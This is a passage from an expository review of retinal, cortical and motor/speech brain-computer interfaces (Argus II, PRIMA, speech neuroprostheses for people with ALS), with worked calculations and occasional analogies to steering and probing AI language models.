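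Current spread does more harm in the eye than in the ear, probably in part because neighbouring retinal cells can carry opposite messages. In the cochlea, neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring notes, so the spread only blurs the right sound. The retina's map of space is localised and orderly, but a cell's position on it shows only where a signal comes from, not what kind of signal it is.

### Streaks instead of dots

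Axons cause a second problem. They cross the inner surface of the retina, where Argus II sits, to reach the optic nerve. If current excites an axon halfway along, the resulting pulse is the same as one that started at the cell body. The user therefore sees light in the part of the visual field that corresponds to the cell body, which may be far from the electrode.

Beyeler and colleagues tested this explanation with four blind users, three with Argus II and one with its 16-electrode predecessor. They stimulated one electrode at a time, testing each five times, and the users drew the phosphene they saw. To measure how accurately the users could draw, the researchers also had them explore shapes made of felt with their hands and draw those. Most of the phosphenes were ovals, wedges, lines or arcs, and few were round spots. One woman drew only thin lines. The phosphenes varied much more between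 electrodes than between repeated trials on the same electrode.

The researchers then placed each user's implant on a map of axon paths derived from photographs of 55 human eyes. In their axon-map model, the effect of an electrode on a given point of an axon is

I = exp(−s² / 2ρ²) × exp(−b² / 2λ²)

where s is the distance from that point to the electrode and b is the distance from that point to the axon's own cell body. The constant ρ describes how far the effect spreads sideways, and λ describes how far it spreads along the axon. Wherever I is above about 0.61, the model predicts light at the position of the cell body.

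For one user, the best fit was ρ = 437 µm and λ = 1,420 µm. On the retina, 1,000 µm corresponds to about 3.6 degrees of the visual field, or seven times the width of the full moon. If an electrode lies directly over an axon, 1,000 µm from its cell body, then s is 0, the first factor is 1 and the second is 0.78, so the user should see light at the cell body's position. If the cell body is instead 1,000 µm to the side of the electrode and its axon comes no closer, the first factor falls to 0.07, so the user should see nothing there. The phosphene is therefore long and narrow. For the woman who drew only thin lines, λ was about ten times ρ.

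The rival "scoreboard" model uses only the first factor, the distance from the electrode to the point where the light should appear, so it always predicts a round spot. Beyeler and colleagues fitted both models to all but one of a user's electrodes and predicted the drawings for the one left out. The axon-map model was more accurate for all four users, often by a factor of ten. It predicted exact angles less well. The axon paths explained between 39 and 57 per cent of the variation in orientation for three users, but only 2 per cent for the woman who drew thin lines.

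The model also suggests that moving the electrodes closer to the cells will not fix the problem, although this seems to help in the cochlea. In the simulations, an electrode touching the retina produced a long streak instead of a small dot, and lifting it by a millimetre produced a large, rounder blob. Beyeler and colleagues suggest that designers might do better to accept the streaks and build images out of them.

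### Two electrodes at once

That would be possible only if the elements keep their shape when several appear together. Hou, Nanduri and colleagues tested this for pairs in *Axonal stimulation affects the linear summation of single-point perception* (2024). They reanalysed about 3,500 drawings by three Argus II users, roughly a quarter of them made after two electrodes had delivered current simultaneously. Sometimes the two phosphenes appeared side by side. One man saw an arc from the first electrode, an oval from the second, and an arc next to an oval when both were active. Sometimes they merged, as when a small dot and a long arc became a single arc. Users saw one phosphene on 53 per cent of the paired trials and two on 43 per cent.

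Hou and colleagues measured the area, outline, length and width of each drawing and found that the sum of the values for two single points predicted the value for the pair, with a slope between 0.59 and 0.69 across all users. A slope of 1 would mean that sizes add exactly, and 0.5 that the pair looks like the average of the two. They conclude that two-point perception is a linear sum and that this supports independent channels.

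That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The researchers forced the fitted line through zero, and since sizes are always positive, almost any data would then give a slope clearly above zero. The correlations are more informative. They ranged from 0.48 for area to 0.71 for width across all users, but one man's correlation for area was only 0.16. The measurements also leave out much of what matters for recognising an object. For example, a drawing of the letter L can have the same total area and length as a drawing of two unconnected strokes.

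In two of the three users, the number of phosphenes rose with the distance between the axon bundles under the two electrodes. Distance along a bundle made no significant difference. Two electrodes over the same fibres can therefore act as one channel even if they are far apart on the retina. Hou and colleagues recommend placing each electrode over a different bundle instead of arranging the electrodes in a square grid.

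The results give some support to composability, since what one electrode adds is roughly predictable while another is active, but less to separability, because more than half of the pairs produced one merged shape. Participants never had more than two electrodes active at a time, and a letter needs many more.

### An implant one step earlier

PRIMA avoids the axons by sitting on the other side of the retina, where the photoreceptors used to be. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the processed image into the eye as near-infrared light, which the user can't see. The implant is a chip 2 mm wide and 30 µm thick. Each pixel turns the light into current that stimulates the bipolar cells above it. The light also powers the chip, so it needs no wires.

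Stimulating bipolar cells leaves part of the coding to the patient's own retina, because their signals pass through the remaining circuits, which determine when each ganglion cell fires. An implant that stimulates ganglion cells directly has to supply the firing pattern itself. Jensen, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing the fidelity of a photovoltaic subretinal prosthesis for human patients*, attribute PRIMA's results partly to its use of the remaining circuits. They also note that its users have not reported distorted shapes, which suggests that the current does not excite passing axons.

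*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial. Surgeons at 17 hospitals in five European countries implanted the device in 38 people with geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration (AMD) in which the photoreceptors in the centre of the retina die and those at the edges survive. By 12 months three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable, so the researchers tested 32. Of these, 26 could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before surgery. The mean gain was 25.5 letters, or about five lines.

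The trial had no control group, and everyone knew who had an implant. Practice with eye charts probably doesn't explain the gain, because the same eyes showed no change without the glasses. Magnification is a more serious complication, since the glasses can enlarge the image up to 12 times and participants were free to use this during the test. When the researchers switched the zoom off and projected test letters directly onto the chip, mean acuity was 20/417. People needed an acuity of 20/320 or worse to enter the trial, so the implant alone was no sharper than the peripheral vision many of them already had. The gain of 25.5 letters therefore reflects the implant and magnification together. Magnification alone probably doesn't explain all of it, since Holz and colleagues report a typical gain of about 12 letters for telescopes implanted in the eye, but no trial has compared the two devices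 directly.

Learning seems to matter here as it does with cochlear implants. Only 20 of 35 participants had reached the ten-letter mark at six months. By the end of the year, 27 of 32 could read letters, numbers or words at home with the device. A questionnaire about daily life showed no improvement, but Holz and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect one and that the questionnaire may not suit people with such poor sight.

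The operation also carried risks. Nineteen participants had 26 serious adverse events, most often raised pressure in the eye. Most occurred within two months of surgery and resolved within another two. The researchers classed four as severe, including a detached retina. The area of dead retina grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes and by 2.5 in the other eyes. The researchers attributed the difference to the surgery. Average natural acuity did not fall.

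In July 2026 PRIMA received a CE mark, which allows its maker, Science Corporation, to sell it in 30 European countries. In November the company was still seeking approval in the United States (Stan, 2026, *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*).

The cell layer may not explain the whole difference between the two implants. In an interview with Retinal Physician, a magazine for eye specialists, Science Corporation's medical director largely attributed the difference to it, and added that Argus II users could not distinguish letters of any size. Beyeler and colleagues' account of slow letter recognition contradicts that last claim. PRIMA also has six times as many contacts as Argus II, packed far more closely. Argus II users had retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that in its severe late stage destroys about 70 per cent of ganglion cells but only about 20 per cent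 of bipolar cells. An earlier implant under the retina, Alpha-IMS, reached 20/546 at best, which fits the idea that this position helps. As with the brainstem implants for hearing, though, no trial has changed only the point where the signal enters.

The remaining circuits also repair less than one might hope. Carleton and Oesch (2026) note in *Inhibitory Circuits Can Restore OFF Pathway Responses in Retinal Prostheses* that people with retinal implants see bright shapes but no dark ones. To find out why, they placed retinas from mice with inherited degeneration on an electrode array, with the photoreceptor side against the electrodes as in PRIMA, and recorded from single ganglion cells. One strong pulse made 56 of 107 cells fire. They filled 19 cells with dye and identified them by shape. The nine that had fired were all ON cells, and the ten that had not were all OFF cells.

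A rapid burst of ten pulses made every cell fire, but often at the wrong time. Of 43 OFF cells, 27 fired during the burst or just after it, as an ON cell would. Only 12 fired after the delay normal for an OFF cell. These 12 belonged to one subtype and fired because they rebounded after the burst inhibited them. This suggests that a suitable pattern of pulses could restore some dark signals. The evidence so far comes from mouse tissue, and the researchers classified most of the cells by their response to a single pulse rather than by their shape.

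### How pixel size limits acuity

The figure of 20/417 is almost exactly what the size of PRIMA's pixels predicts. Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system*, give the calculation. A person with 20/20 vision can just make out 30 pairs of dark and light stripes in one degree of the visual field. One degree covers 288 µm of retina, and a screen needs at least two pixels to show one pair of stripes, one dark and one light. The pixel size that matches normal vision is therefore

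288 / (30 × 2) = 4.8 µm

PRIMA's pixels are 100 µm wide, which is 20.8 times larger, and 20 × 20.8 is about 417.

The match implies that neighbouring pixels act as largely separate channels, unlike neighbouring electrodes in the cochlea. One reason is that each pixel has its own return electrode around its edge, so the current flows only a short way through the tissue. The match may slightly overstate this separation, because small eye movements could hide some blur. Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues point out that these movements can improve resolution by up to 30 per cent beyond the pixel limit, because the eye samples the same image from slightly different positions.

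Zoom gets around the limit but narrows the view. The chip covers about 7 degrees of the visual field, so at 12 times magnification it shows just over half a degree of the scene, about the width of the full moon. That may be enough to read a word letter by letter, but it's too narrow for looking around a room.

Smaller pixels would help without this drawback. By the same calculation, 20 µm pixels would give an acuity of about 20/83. Shrinking the present design doesn't work well, because smaller pixels produce a shallower electric field, and in patients a layer of debris about 40 µm thick separates the chip from the bipolar cells. Jensen and colleagues propose putting each electrode on a pillar that reaches through the debris. In their computer model, 20 µm pixels with pillars stimulate bipolar cells more strongly than the present chip does, with similar contrast. In rats, acuity with 20 µm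 pixels has already reached the animals' natural limit.

But sight depends on shading as well as sharpness. PRIMA users describe smooth white lines and can distinguish seven shades at most. That is enough for letters, which consist of a few strokes on a plain background. Faces have subtler shading, and three users who looked at faces could make out only parts, such as the outline or the hair. They described the faces as "cloud white" or "completely blurred". Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues thickened the eyebrows, eyes and lips in the camera image, then blurred it with a simulation of the implant. The thickening helped sighted volunteers recognise emotions, but no PRIMA user has tested it yet.

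### Stimulating one cell at a time, and the visual cortex

Could a finer device on the ganglion cells write the retina's real code? Vasireddy and colleagues tried this in pieces of macaque and human retina, using 512 electrodes 30 µm apart. They passed different currents through three neighbouring electrodes at once, so that the combined field would excite one cell and spare its neighbours. They scored the result as

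selectivity = p × (1 − q)

where p is the probability that the target cell fires and q is the same probability for the non-target cell most likely to fire. If these are 70 and 30 per cent, the score is 0.49. With single electrodes, 22 of 65 cells reached a score above 0.5. With three electrodes, 37 did. The other 28 never did, although the researchers had time to test only some of the possible groups of electrodes.

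The method requires recording as well as stimulation, because the researchers had to check whether neighbouring cells had fired. It also takes a great deal of calibration. In one example with three cells and three electrodes, an efficient search still needed about 10,000 test pulses. Near the cell body, the combined effect of currents from different electrodes was usually a weighted sum, but along the axon a nerve impulse could start at several places, and the effect was no longer a weighted sum.

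Some people have no working retina or optic nerve, so engineers have also placed electrodes on or in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. The cortex has a map of the visual field too, and stimulating a point on it produces a phosphene. Hou and colleagues summarise attempts to combine these phosphenes into shapes. Monkeys with electrodes inside the cortex could identify the intended shape, but people with the same technology could not always. People with electrodes on the cortical surface recognised shapes when the stimulation moved from one electrode to the next, like a letter traced on someone's palm. With Orion, another surface implant, patterns from many electrodes looked smaller and simpler than the sum of the single phosphenes. Producing phosphenes in the right places is evidently not enough for a person to see a letter.

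### Steering a model into an unfamiliar state

Steering an AI model is much more precise than electrically stimulating the retina. A researcher who adds αd to a layer's activations changes every number in the layer by a known amount, and no passing fibres carry the change somewhere else. The nearest counterpart to current spread is the overlap between feature directions. But even an exact change can put a system into a state it would never reach by itself. For example, ON and OFF cells can each fire normally but in a combination that no scene produces.

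If the three features at 120 degrees each have a strength that always lies between 0 and 1, no mixture of them gives a point more than 1 away from the centre.

| Before the push | Push | Result | Can an ordinary input produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing active | d₁ | (1, 0) | Yes, feature 1 alone |
| Nothing active | 2d₁ | (2, 0) | No, it is too far from the centre |
| Feature 2 active | d₁ | (0.5, 0.87) | Only if features 1 and 2 can occur together |

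The second row shows a push that is too strong. The third shows the model's version of the ON and OFF problem. If feature 1 meant "the text is in French" and feature 2 meant "the text is in German", a push of normal size could still produce a state that almost never occurred in training. A straight push can also miss the natural states when they lie on a curve, as the days of the week do in some language models.

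Researchers sometimes set features well above their normal range. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, and the model described itself as the bridge. The result shows that the feature affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength, just as a phosphene from a strong pulse reveals little about how the same cells contribute to ordinary sight.

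In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well steering works for 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They steered each model towards a concept while it answered ordinary requests. Another model then rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score combined the three ratings and was zero if any of them was zero. Steering with SAE features scored below 0.2 on average, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9. Prompting may have done better because a prompt is an input, so it can only lead to states the model can reach by itself.

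Another reason may be that the researchers were steering with the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, separated features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it, and found that the two were rarely the same. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and brought it close to methods trained on labelled examples. Much of the poor result in AxBench therefore seems to come from the choice of features rather than a general failure of steering. Argus II has a similar mismatch. The cells under an electrode would normally respond to light from one part of the scene, but stimulating that spot also makes the patient see light elsewhere, because of the axons that pass through it.

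An unusual state isn't always harmful. PRIMA stimulates the retina in separate dots, which no natural scene does, yet its users see smooth lines. The later stages of a language model may likewise compensate when steering moves a layer slightly outside its normal range. AxBench's ratings cover only the output text, so a fluent answer doesn't show whether the layer left that range. Researchers can check this more directly than eye surgeons can, by comparing the steered activations with a large sample of ordinary ones.

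## How do motor interfaces turn brain activity into movement and words?

The motor cortex often stays active in people who lose the ability to move or speak because of a spinal injury, a stroke, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A motor interface records the cortex's activity while the person tries to move, and engineers can keep adjusting its decoder until the output is right.

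### Adding up arrows

A motor interface first turns brain signals into numbers for the decoder. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, count a spike whenever the voltage on an electrode dips past 4.5 times its typical size, then add up the spikes in bins of 10 to 20 milliseconds. *Human motor decoding from neural signals* notes that many recent decoders do not distinguish between neurons that share an electrode.

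Inoue, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding arm speed during reaching*, give the classic description of how a motor cortex neuron's firing rate y depends on the direction of movement θ:

y = b₀ + m cos(θ − θ_PD)

Here θ_PD is the neuron's preferred direction, in which it fires fastest, b₀ is its baseline rate, and m is the most that movement direction can raise or lower that rate. The population vector is a decoder based on this description. It assigns each neuron an arrow in its preferred direction, scales the arrow by the neuron's change from baseline, and adds up the arrows. A neuron firing below its baseline gets a reversed arrow.

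In a simple example, four neurons each fire fastest for movement in a different direction, either right, up, left or down. Each has a baseline rate of 20 spikes a second, which rises or falls by at most 10. The person tries to move at 37 degrees above rightward, an angle with a cosine of about 0.8 and a sine of about 0.6.

| Preferred direction | Spikes per second | Change from baseline | Arrow (right, up) |
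|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | +8 | (8, 0) |
| Up | 26 | +6 | (0, 6) |
| Left | 12 | −8 | (8, 0) |
| Down | 14 | −6 | (0, 6) |
| Sum | | | (16, 12) |

The sum points 37 degrees upwards, as intended. No single neuron's firing rate could have shown this direction. The neuron that prefers right, for example, would fire just as fast for a movement 37 degrees downwards.

Real spike counts are noisy. In a tenth of a second these neurons would typically fire about 3, 3, 1 and 1 times. If the counts happened to be 3, 2, 1 and 2, the vector would point straight to the right. Decoders therefore need to use many neurons or average over time.

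The preferred directions also need to be evenly spread. Without the neuron that prefers left, the sum is (8, 12), which points 56 degrees upwards instead of 37. *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* gives the usual correction, the optimal linear estimator:

v̂ = (BᵀB)⁻¹ Bᵀ r

In this example, r is the list of changes from baseline and each row of B is one neuron's preferred direction. Two of the three remaining neurons contribute to the vertical part and one to the horizontal part, so the correction halves the vertical part. The result is (8, 6), which again points at 37 degrees.

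Neither method works if the description of the neurons is badly wrong. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, the population vector performed much worse than more complex decoders because most of the cells responded to two opposite directions of motion, so their arrows largely cancelled out. Motor cortex has a milder version of this problem. Inoue and colleagues found that many neurons there also fire faster when the arm moves faster, whatever the direction. A decoder that models only direction decodes the extra spikes incorrectly, which can make the cursor drift when it should be still and bend its path when it moves.

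They therefore tried direct regression, which finds the weights that best convert recorded firing rates into known velocities, without describing individual neurons. When a monkey controlled a cursor with its brain activity, direct regression gave straighter paths than the linear estimator, and the monkey stopped inside the target more often. A small neural network made the paths slightly straighter than direct regression did, but did not significantly improve stopping.

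### Combining a prediction with new evidence

The decoders so far treat each moment separately, although a cursor's velocity rarely changes much in a tenth of a second. The Kalman filter makes use of this. *Less is more* gives its update as

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + K (zₜ − H A xₜ₋₁)

where x is the state of the cursor, such as its position and velocity, and z is the list of firing rates. The matrix A predicts the new state from the old one, and H converts that prediction into the firing rates one would expect to see. The bracket is the difference between the recorded and expected rates. K, the Kalman gain, sets how much this difference changes the estimate.

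Suppose the filter predicts a speed of 10 cm a second, and a neuron fires 2 spikes a second above baseline for every centimetre per second. The predicted firing rate is then 20 spikes a second above baseline. If the recorded rate is 26 above baseline, the speed calculated from the neuron alone would be 13 cm a second. The filter multiplies the difference of 6 spikes a second by a gain, here 0.2, and adds the result to its prediction, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 11.2 cm a second. Noisier neurons lead to a smaller gain, which keeps the estimate closer to the prediction.

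To fit H, engineers need examples in which they know what the person was trying to do. A paralysed person can't supply these by moving an arm, so engineers display a target and assume the person is aiming at it. Monkeys can move their arms, but the recorded movement may not match what they intended. *Making brain–machine interfaces robust to future neural variability* describes a Kalman filter trained on recorded movements that researchers first rotated to point straight at the target.

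Newer decoders learn more complicated relations over longer stretches of time. A recurrent neural network keeps a running summary of past activity and updates it with each new bin. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, compares each moment directly with earlier ones. *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* (Lachi, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested both on recordings from monkeys. For reaches from a central point to a target, a linear decoder explained 68 per cent of the variation in movement and a recurrent network 91 per cent. For reaches between random targets, the figures were 61 and 78 per cent. Transformers trained on a single session did slightly worse than the recurrent network on both tasks.

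Lachi and colleagues then gave their transformers about 6.5 extra hours of movement data without neural recordings. This raised the explained variation on new tasks by about one percentage point in three of four comparisons, and by less in the fourth. The gain is small, but it can't come from better knowledge of the neurons, since the extra data included no recordings of them. The decoder had learned more about which movements are likely, as the matrix A does for a Kalman filter.

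### From attempted speech to text

Speech decoders usually estimate phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett, Kunz and colleagues reported the first such system with a large vocabulary. Their participant, a woman with ALS known as T12, could no longer speak intelligibly. While she attempted to say sentences shown on a screen, a recurrent network estimated the probability of each phoneme every 80 milliseconds. A language model then chose the most likely sentence, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. She averaged 62 words a minute, and the system got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong.

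Training such a network is difficult because the researchers know which sentence T12 attempted, but not exactly when T12 attempted each phoneme. A method called connectionist temporal classification handles this by letting the network output a "blank" at any step, then merging repeated phonemes and removing the blanks. The outputs "k, k, blank, a, t" and "blank, k, a, a, t" both become "k, a, t". Training raises the total probability of all the outputs that reduce to the right sentence, so the researchers do not need to know which of them has the correct timing.

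Card and colleagues worked with T15, a man with ALS who was 45 when he joined the trial. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in his speech motor cortex. Every 80 milliseconds, his system estimates the probabilities of 39 phonemes, silence and a blank, and a language model turns these into words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. When he finishes a sentence, a larger model lists the most likely versions and a large language model re-ranks them. This final step took a median of 1.8 seconds with the newest decoder. A synthetic voice modelled on his own can then read the result aloud.

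For the first nine months he could use the system only when a researcher was present. After that, his carers spent about 20 minutes a day connecting it, and he used it whenever he liked. Over nearly two years he used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before he had the system, he managed about 7 words a minute through an expert interpreter and 6 with a head-controlled mouse. He also used the same implant to move a computer cursor, and he kept a full-time job.

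| Setting | Measure | Result | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted sentences, spoken with voice | Words correct | Over 99% | 30.6 |
| Prompted sentences, mouthed silently | Words correct | 96.5% | 49.7 |
| Everyday use | Sentences fully correct at once | 53.3% | 56 |

The drop in the last row is smaller than it looks, because one wrong word makes a whole sentence count as wrong. His everyday sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word independently had a 96.5 per cent chance of being right, about 68 per cent of such sentences would be fully correct. On the same assumption, getting 53.3 per cent of sentences fully correct corresponds to getting about 94 per cent of words right. This is a rough estimate, and the true word accuracy would be lower if errors tend to cluster in the same sentences.

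T15 corrected another 12.9 per cent of the sentences himself and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct, meaning that at least about two thirds of the words were right. The paper's headline figure of 92 per cent "at least mostly correct" combines all three groups. Only he knew what he had meant to say, so nobody else could check his ratings. He had a reason to be honest, because the researchers used sentences he marked as correct to retrain the decoder.

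Everyday speech was also harder to decode for other reasons. The participant came to prefer mouthing words silently because it tired him less, but the decoder made more errors when he did. Accuracy varied with fatigue, topic and speaking rate. For most of the period, the system also used an older phoneme decoder. Card and colleagues acknowledge that decoding was not consistently as accurate in conversation as with prompted sentences.

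### What the language model adds

Researchers measure errors at two stages. The phoneme error rate usually describes the network's output before a language model has changed it, and the word error rate describes the final text. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) gives the formula for both:

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra items, and N is the number of items in the correct sentence. Willett and colleagues report both rates for T12's vocalised speech.

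| Language model | Phoneme error | Word error |
|---|---|---|
| 50-word vocabulary | 21.4% | 9.1% |
| 125,000-word vocabulary | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| 125,000-word vocabulary, improved model | 19.7% | 17.4% |

The last two rows use the same neural recordings and the same phoneme estimates, so the 6.4-percentage-point improvement comes entirely from the language model. The first row had slightly more phoneme errors than the second but fewer than half as many word errors. Part of that difference could come from easier test sentences. To check, Willett and colleagues decoded the 50-word recordings again with larger vocabularies. Only vocabularies of about 50 to 100 words kept most of the advantage, and errors levelled off at around 1,000 words.

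A rough calculation suggests that the language model corrects many decoding errors. English words in conversation have about three or four phonemes. If a fifth of phonemes are wrong and the errors fall at random, about half of all words contain at least one error. In the final text, about a quarter of words were wrong, or a sixth with the improved model. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a similar effect from an earlier speech implant, where a language model lowered the median word error rate by 35 percentage points.

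The repair works by weighing two kinds of evidence. In simplified form, the system looks for the sentence W with the highest value of

log P(phonemes of W | neural activity) + λ log P(W)

The first term comes from the neural signal and the second from the language model, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the signal favours "bear" over "pear" by 60 to 40, a plausible confusion because the lips move in nearly the same way for both. After "I ate a ripe", a language model might assign "pear" 50 times the probability of "bear". With λ at 1, "pear" wins by about 33 to 1. This is nearly always the right choice, but a person who meant "bear" would have trouble producing that word.

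The best weight to give the language model depends on the quality of the brain signal. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) tested this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, while thirteen musicians listened to or imagined two poems. Decoding worked best with an intermediate weight in both cases, but the best weight was higher for imagined speech, which gave a weaker signal.

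The neural signal still supplies information that no language model could provide. Willett and colleagues tested their system on sentences it had never encountered, and estimated that doubling the number of electrodes would cut word errors by nearly half, all else being equal. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) covers T15's first eight months with the implant. His system used twice as many electrodes as T12's and reached a word error rate of 2.5 per cent. The extra electrodes probably helped, but he also spoke at half T12's speed, and the researchers had improved the language model.

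The 2026 results for speech are mixed. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) reports that a decoder without a language model got 23.8 per cent of characters wrong. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) reports a phoneme error rate of 14.3 per cent, well below T12's original 19.7. But its word error rate was 19.4 per cent, higher than the 17.4 per cent that Willett and colleagues reached with less accurate phoneme decoding, so better phoneme decoding doesn't guarantee better text.

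*Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) compares systems that first produce text, using a 125,000-word language model, with one that produces speech directly. On sentences from the training data, the two approaches were within one percentage point of each other. On new sentences, the text-based systems did better, with word error rates of 20.6 to 22.9 per cent. This suggests that a language model helps most when the decoder is given word sequences it hasn't learned.

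Some newer systems combine the two stages in one network. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes one that reached a word error rate of 10.2 per cent on T12's data by combining several models, compared with 24.7 per cent for the previous best of this type. The system contains a pretrained language model, so its knowledge of English is harder to separate from the neural evidence. Even a "raw" phoneme error rate does not separate them completely, because a recurrent network trained on English sentences can learn which phonemes tend to follow one another.

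A language model also makes errors harder to spot. T15 rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. The *Peer Review File* published with the 2026 paper describes a more extreme case, in which the system sometimes detected speech and produced nonsense sentences when T15 had apparently fallen asleep. The system can only output words from its vocabulary, so it turns even noise into words.

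For this reason, *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) recommends benchmarks that separate neural evidence from language priors, meaning what the language model would predict without that evidence. A simple control is to run the language model without brain data. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) includes this control and attributes part of its decoder's success to a language model matched to the limited range of sentences in the task.

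### Labels, likely outputs and a willing user

These decoders have three advantages besides a usable signal. First, researchers know the correct output during training. T12 attempted 10,850 sentences shown on a screen. After only 30 minutes of prompted speech, T15's system could decode a 50-word vocabulary with over 99 per cent accuracy. At home, he kept labelling data by confirming or correcting what the system wrote.

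Strong expectations about the output also help decoding, because most strings of phonemes are not English sentences and most sequences of velocities are not arm movements. If someone tried to say a random string of syllables, the language model would help little and might make decoding less accurate. T15 can spell out, letter by letter, names that are missing from the vocabulary.

The user's cooperation is harder to measure. People and monkeys who can see the cursor adjust their own brain activity to compensate for a decoder's faults. *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies* cites a comparison in which most subjects performed about equally well with several decoders, even when the preferred directions were unevenly spread. Good cursor control is therefore weak evidence that the decoder describes the neurons correctly. Users of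 speech decoders have less chance to compensate because feedback arrives 160 to 240 milliseconds late. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that a decoder can also recover the gist of what someone hears or imagines from brain scans, without an implant, but only if the person cooperates.

The evidence comes from very few people. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (Khan, Kallis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature up to October 2024 and found 15 studies of communication through electrodes inside the cortex, covering 29 cases. Only two of the ALS cases involved attempted speech. T15's results may depend partly on unusually clear signals.

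### Decoding without a list of features

A decoder can work well without a list of the features the brain itself uses. Card and colleagues took their phoneme labels from a pronunciation dictionary, not from anything they had found in the cortex, which may well organise speech differently. Willett and colleagues measured how similar consonants were in the neural activity their network associated with each one. These similarities correlated at 0.61 with similarities in how an able-bodied speaker moved the mouth. The activity may therefore represent movements of the lips and tongue, which a decoder can translate into phonemes because movements and phonemes are closely related. Similarly, *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes motor cortex neurons that each respond during movements of several fingers, but whose population vector closely matched the actual movement.

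A supervised probe reads an AI model in much the same way. Direct regression is a linear probe applied to firing rates, with velocity as the chosen variable. In both cases, high accuracy shows that the variable can be recovered from the activity, but the variable may not be one of the parts the system works with. A sparse autoencoder has no labels or user feedback to correct a wrong feature, so its dictionary can reconstruct the activations well with features that differ from the ones the model uses. The success of speech implants is therefore encouraging for probes, but it is little evidence that an unsupervised method will find the right features.

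## Does each function have its own place?

The motor cortex has perhaps the best-known map in neuroscience. From the 1930s onwards, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues stimulated points on patients' brains and noted which part of the body moved. Textbooks turned the results into the homunculus, a distorted human figure drawn along the motor cortex, with its feet at the midline and its face low on the side. Neuroscientists call this layout somatotopy. If somatotopy held strictly, each body part would have its own area, and an electrode array in the hand area could read only hand movements.

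The data behind the drawing were less tidy. Stimulation produced movements at only about half of the sites, and the areas for different body parts overlapped a good deal, as Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues recount in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (2023). They redrew the map by scanning a few people for many hours each with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The foot, hand and mouth have their own areas, but three other regions alternate with them. Averages from several large studies showed the same pattern. The three regions between them respond to many different movements, and in one task they were more active while people planned a movement than while they made it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that these regions help to plan whole-body actions.

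The layout within each area also differs from the drawing. The fingers are at the centre of the hand area, with the wrist, elbow and shoulder further out on both sides, so a shoulder movement produces two peaks of activity instead of one. The new map still assigns functions to places, but the functions now include planning as well as moving particular body parts. But each point in these scans averages over many neurons, so they can't show what single neurons respond to.

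### Speech signals in the hand area

Implanted electrodes have recorded speech-related activity in the "hand knob", the part of the motor cortex most closely associated with the hand. In *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (2019), Stavisky, Willett and colleagues recorded from two people, T5 and T8, who had paralysed limbs but could still speak. Each had two electrode arrays in the hand knob. The participants heard a syllable and repeated it after a signal. Activity changed during speech on 73 of T5's 104 working electrodes and on 47 of T8's 101.

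A decoder identified the spoken syllable 85 per cent of the time for T5 and 55 per cent for T8, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The same method did little better than chance on activity recorded just after the participants heard the syllable, so the signal came mainly from speaking rather than hearing. Of the 25 neurons that responded during speech, 24 also responded when the participants moved their lips, tongue or jaw without speaking.

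Attempted arm movements still changed the hand area's activity about 2.8 times as much as speech and face movements did. Stavisky and colleagues warn that years of paralysis may have altered the participants' brains, so the hand area of an able-bodied person might respond less to speech. A 2020 study by Willett and colleagues found that single electrodes in the hand area responded to movements of the entire body.

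### A cursor controlled from speech cortex

T15, the man with ALS who used a speech implant at home, had all four of his arrays in the part of the motor cortex associated with speech. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test, asking whether he could also use these arrays to move a cursor.

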